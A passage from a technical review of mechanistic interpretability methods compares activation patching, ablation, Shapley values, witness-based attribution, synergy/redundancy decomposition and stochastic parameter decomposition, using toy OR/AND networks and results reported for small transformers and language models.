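These differ by $c_i(\text{donor})$, so they agree only if the component contributes nothing on the donor prompt.

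Khemais constructs a case in which every patch reverses the decision but no single ablation does. Each of three components contributes −0.5 on the receiver and 1 on the donor, and the rest of the network adds 0.5 on both.

| Intervention on the receiver | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | No |
| Patch any one component | 0.5 | Yes |
| Ablate any one component | −0.5 | No |
| Ablate all three | 0.5 | Yes |

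A researcher who only patched would conclude that each component is sufficient to change the answer, while one who only ablated would conclude that each is unnecessary. Both would be right about the decision, but measuring the score would reveal that every component contributes, because each ablation moves the score halfway to zero. The OR network is harder to diagnose because a single ablation doesn't change its score at all.

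Khemais presents the theory as a contrast between patching activations and editing weights, but also proves that removing the same part of a single component affects everything downstream identically whether it is removed through the weights or the activation. The disagreement between patching and editing must come from the replacement value, since ablation removes the component's contribution and patching inserts the donor's.

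To test the theory, Khemais trained small transformers to look up values in a list of key–value pairs. A marker indicated whether the token in the query was the key itself or a scrambled version of it. At one site, patching reversed the decision on 85% of test pairs, while ablation left 57% of answers correct. In another network, ablating one head made the network unscramble keys that were not scrambled, on 93% of the relevant prompts. Ablating the MLP block in the same layer as well had an effect that could not be predicted from the single ablation. The network then made the opposite mistake, treating scrambled keys as unscrambled on 98% of the relevant prompts.

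The additive theory can't explain that reversal by itself, because under it, removing one component leaves the others' contributions unchanged. In a real transformer, an MLP block takes input from the heads in its own layer, so removing those heads can change what the block contributes. Khemais measured how far this interaction moved the score, to see whether it predicted the theory's failures. In the first 14 combinations of network and ablated set, the theory worked whenever the interaction was below about 6.8 logits and failed whenever it was above about 9.9, with no cases in between.

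Khemais then applied the same cutoff to all 39 possible combinations, 25 of them new, using fresh inputs. Nine did not fit the cutoff, including six of the new ones, and seven fell inside the previously empty gap, so Khemais withdrew it. The theory still tended to be less accurate when the interaction was larger, with a rank correlation of −0.83 across all combinations and −0.85 among the new ones. A large interaction is therefore a warning that effects won't add up, but these tests don't establish a threshold for real language models.

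### Averaging over sets with Shapley values

Shapley values deal with interactions by averaging a component's effect over many states of the rest of the network. They come from a 1953 solution to the problem of dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. To apply them to ablation, put the components in a random order, ablate them one after another without restoring any, and record how much extra harm each removal does. A component's Shapley value is its average extra harm over all possible orders. With $n$ components, this equals

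$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where the sum covers every set $S$ that does not contain component $i$. The values always add up to the harm from ablating everything, so they neither miss the OR nor count the AND twice. For more than a few components, researchers have to estimate them from a sample of orders. Each order takes 144 runs per prompt for the heads of GPT-2 small.

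In the OR network, ablating A does no harm if A is ablated first and a harm of 1 if it is ablated second, so its Shapley value is ½. In the AND network, ablating A does a harm of 1 if A is ablated first and none if it is ablated second, so its value is also ½. Shapley values therefore give the same answer for two opposite arrangements. They also give ½ each to a component that normally produces the whole output and to a backup that acts only when the first component is damaged. Another weakness is that, on average, half of the other components have already been ablated when a component's turn comes, so much of the average describes badly damaged networks.

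### Averaging over which components stay fixed

*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) starts from an old puzzle about causes. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock breaks it first. If she had not thrown, Billy's rock would have broken it anyway, so her throw seems to make no difference. But if we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle, the bottle would not have broken without her throw, which identifies her throw as the cause. Facts held fixed in this way are called witnesses.

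In a language model, the method works as follows:

1. Choose a set of components and replace their values with those from an altered prompt.
2. Choose some later components as witnesses and hold them at their values from the original run, so that they can't compensate.
3. Let everything else recompute, and measure how much the difference between the right and wrong answers' logits falls.
4. Repeat with other random sets of ablated components and witnesses, and average the results.

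In GPT-2's circuit for the task with Mary and John, the ordinary effect was 0.14 for the primary name movers and 0.74 for their backups. The effect with witnesses was 1.16 for the primaries and 0.60 for the backups, which matches the roles Wang and colleagues gave them. The backups' ordinary effect of 0.74 suggests that they do more in the intact model than their name implies.

Holding later components fixed can make a component appear important even though it never affects the output. In the erasure network, setting $x$ to zero while holding $f$ at $-u$ lowers the output from 0 to $-u$. Witnesses show what a component would contribute if later ones did not respond, not what the network loses without it.

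Comparing random sets of the same size with and without a component gives a score for that component. This score resembles a Shapley value, but it can be nonzero for an idle component, because a set that contains the idle component has room for one fewer useful one. For example, if there is one idle component and one useful component with an effect of 1, and every set has one member, the idle component scores −1. The scores are therefore only useful for ranking components.

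Sampling enough sets is too slow for large models. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore trained a sampler, JuntaLearner, that learns which heads to include. It starts with large sets, which can contain a head together with its backups, and gradually moves to smaller ones. They compared its rankings with those from exact single-head patching on five tasks in each of three models. Each ranking's score is an average over a range of circuit sizes, with extra weight on small circuits.

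| Score | JuntaLearner, one setting per model | JuntaLearner, best setting per task | Patching single heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance lost when the circuit is patched | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Performance kept when everything else is patched | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Performance lost, minus harm to other tasks | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.47 |

JuntaLearner's advantage is negligible when each model uses one setting. The larger gains come from choosing the best-scoring setting for each task afterwards, which favours JuntaLearner. Speed is a clearer benefit on the largest model, Llama-3.1-8B, where training took at most 16 minutes on the slowest task and exact patching took 97 minutes.

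Holding all eligible later heads fixed as witnesses lowered all three scores in GPT-2 and Llama. In Qwen3-1.7B, it made circuits more specific to their task but worsened the other two scores. One possible reason is that the tests hold nothing fixed, so they give higher scores to circuits whose removal does harm even after backups respond, while holding heads fixed prevents that response. Starting with large sets helped in all three models, so most of the practical gain seems to come from ablating components together.

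### Unique, redundant and synergistic effects

Shapley values, as Jansma (2025) notes in *Decomposing Interventional Causality into Synergistic, Redundant, and Unique Components*, combine kinds of influence that are worth separating. Jansma starts with the causal power of a set of variables, which is the largest change in the expected output that anyone could produce by setting them. Let $M_1$ and $M_2$ be the causal powers of two variables on their own and $M_{12}$ their power together. The joint power then splits into four parts:

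- The redundant part, $\min(M_1, M_2)$, is power that either variable has.
- The unique part of variable 1 is $M_1 - \min(M_1, M_2)$.
- The unique part of variable 2 is $M_2 - \min(M_1, M_2)$.
- The synergistic part, $M_{12} - \max(M_1, M_2)$, is power that requires setting both.

For the OR network, suppose each component is active with probability $p$, independently of the other. Switching A on or off changes the output only when B is inactive, so A's power is $1 - p$. The joint power of A and B is 1. For the AND network, switching A changes the output only when B is active, so A's power is $p$.

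| Network | Redundant | Synergistic | Redundant if $p = 0.9$ | Synergistic if $p = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | $1-p$ | $p$ | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| AND | $p$ | $1-p$ | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Unlike Shapley values, this split distinguishes the two networks unless $p$ is exactly one half. Engineers would call the two components of the OR network redundant, because either can do the other's job. But when both are usually active, Jansma's measure classifies their influence as mostly synergistic, because changing the output requires switching off both.

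The minimum in the definition also has the odd consequence that two components can count as partly redundant and partly synergistic without interacting. Suppose the output is the average of two independent components. Each has a power of ½ and together they have a power of 1, so the split is half redundant and half synergistic, with nothing unique to either. An OR with $p = ½$ gives the same split, but the interaction term from the start of this section distinguishes the two cases, since it is zero for the average. Jansma acknowledges that researchers have criticised this definition of redundancy for its simplicity, and allows for others.

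The number of parts grows from 4 for two variables to 18 for three and 166 for four. Jansma puts the practical limit at about five variables, so the method could compare a few groups of heads, but not all the heads in a model. Its only test on a transformer added words to sentences such as "this movie is" and measured a sentiment classifier's score. The effect of "not bad" was strongly synergistic, the effect of "horribly bad" was redundant, and the effect of "really bad" came mostly from "bad". These results fit the meanings of the phrases, but they don't show how components inside the model interact.

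### Learning what can be ablated on each input

The methods above take the components as given. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, learn the components and their importance at the same time. They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces, each of which reads one direction of its input and writes one direction of its output. For every input $x$, a small extra network predicts an importance $g_c(x)$ between 0 and 1 for each piece $c$. Each training step then multiplies every piece by a random number

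$$m_c = g_c(x) + \big(1 - g_c(x)\big)\,r_c, \qquad r_c \text{ uniform between 0 and 1}$$

A piece with importance 1 always stays intact, and one with importance 0 can be anywhere between intact and fully removed. Training penalises any difference between the altered network's output and the original's. It also penalises high importance, so that the predictor marks as many pieces removable as possible, and it requires the pieces to add up to the original weights.

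Because the random numbers vary independently, components marked as unimportant must be removable in any combination. In the OR network, the predictor can't give both components an importance of 0, because some draws would nearly remove both. It can give 1 to A and 0 to B, or the reverse, and both options meet the training goal equally well. In the AND network, both components need an importance of 1. The total importance therefore distinguishes the two networks, but a component may have a low importance only because the predictor gave the high importance to an interchangeable one.

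Bushnaq and colleagues tested the method on toy networks whose mechanisms they knew. In one that stores five features in two dimensions, the method recovered the five corresponding columns of the weight matrix almost exactly in direction and length. In another, which computes 100 functions with 50 neurons, it found a separate piece of the input weights for each function. When the penalty for importance was too weak, many pieces appeared important for a single feature, and when it was too strong, even necessary pieces got an importance well below 1.

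Random draws can easily miss a harmful combination. If ten unimportant pieces can all substitute for one another, the chance that a draw leaves each of them at less than a tenth of its strength is one in ten billion. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) therefore added an adversary that searches for the combination of partial ablations that does the most damage. The paper applied this method to an entire four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Of about 10,000 pieces in use, an average of 205 were important at each token. Keeping only the pieces with nonzero importance raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.94 nats, a level the original model had reached after 12% of its training.

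The adversary could still severely disrupt the model's output by ablating only pieces marked as unimportant. After 20 steps of search, the KL divergence from the original output was 0.83 nats, which is already a large change in a prediction. It reached 3.8 nats after 80 steps and 40 after 320.

The researchers argue that robustness to combinations matters because, without it, one could invent a separate piece for every training input that reproduces the right output but doesn't reflect how the model works. Such pieces would pass a test that removes all the unimportant ones at once, but they would interfere with each other in other combinations. The researchers don't demand complete robustness, because a determined adversary can add up tiny disturbances from circuits that play no real part in the prediction. They suggest requiring robustness to the ablations that someone might realistically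 perform. An importance of 0 then means that a component is removable in the combinations tested, which is a weaker claim than that the model doesn't use it.

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, applied a related method to single weight matrices in larger models, up to Qwen-3-8B. Sparse features like those of an SAE determine which pieces of the matrix are active on each token, and the active pieces are trained to reproduce the matrix's output. In a test of interpretability on Gemma-2-2B, a language model had to pick out the one example that belonged to a different piece. It succeeded 62% of the time with these pieces and 20% of the time, the rate of guessing, with pieces found by the adversarial method. Cao and colleagues left out the training on random and adversarial ablations, which had mixed or negative effects in their tests. Their pieces are easier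 to interpret, but their training doesn't ensure that the inactive ones can be removed in any combination without changing the model's prediction.
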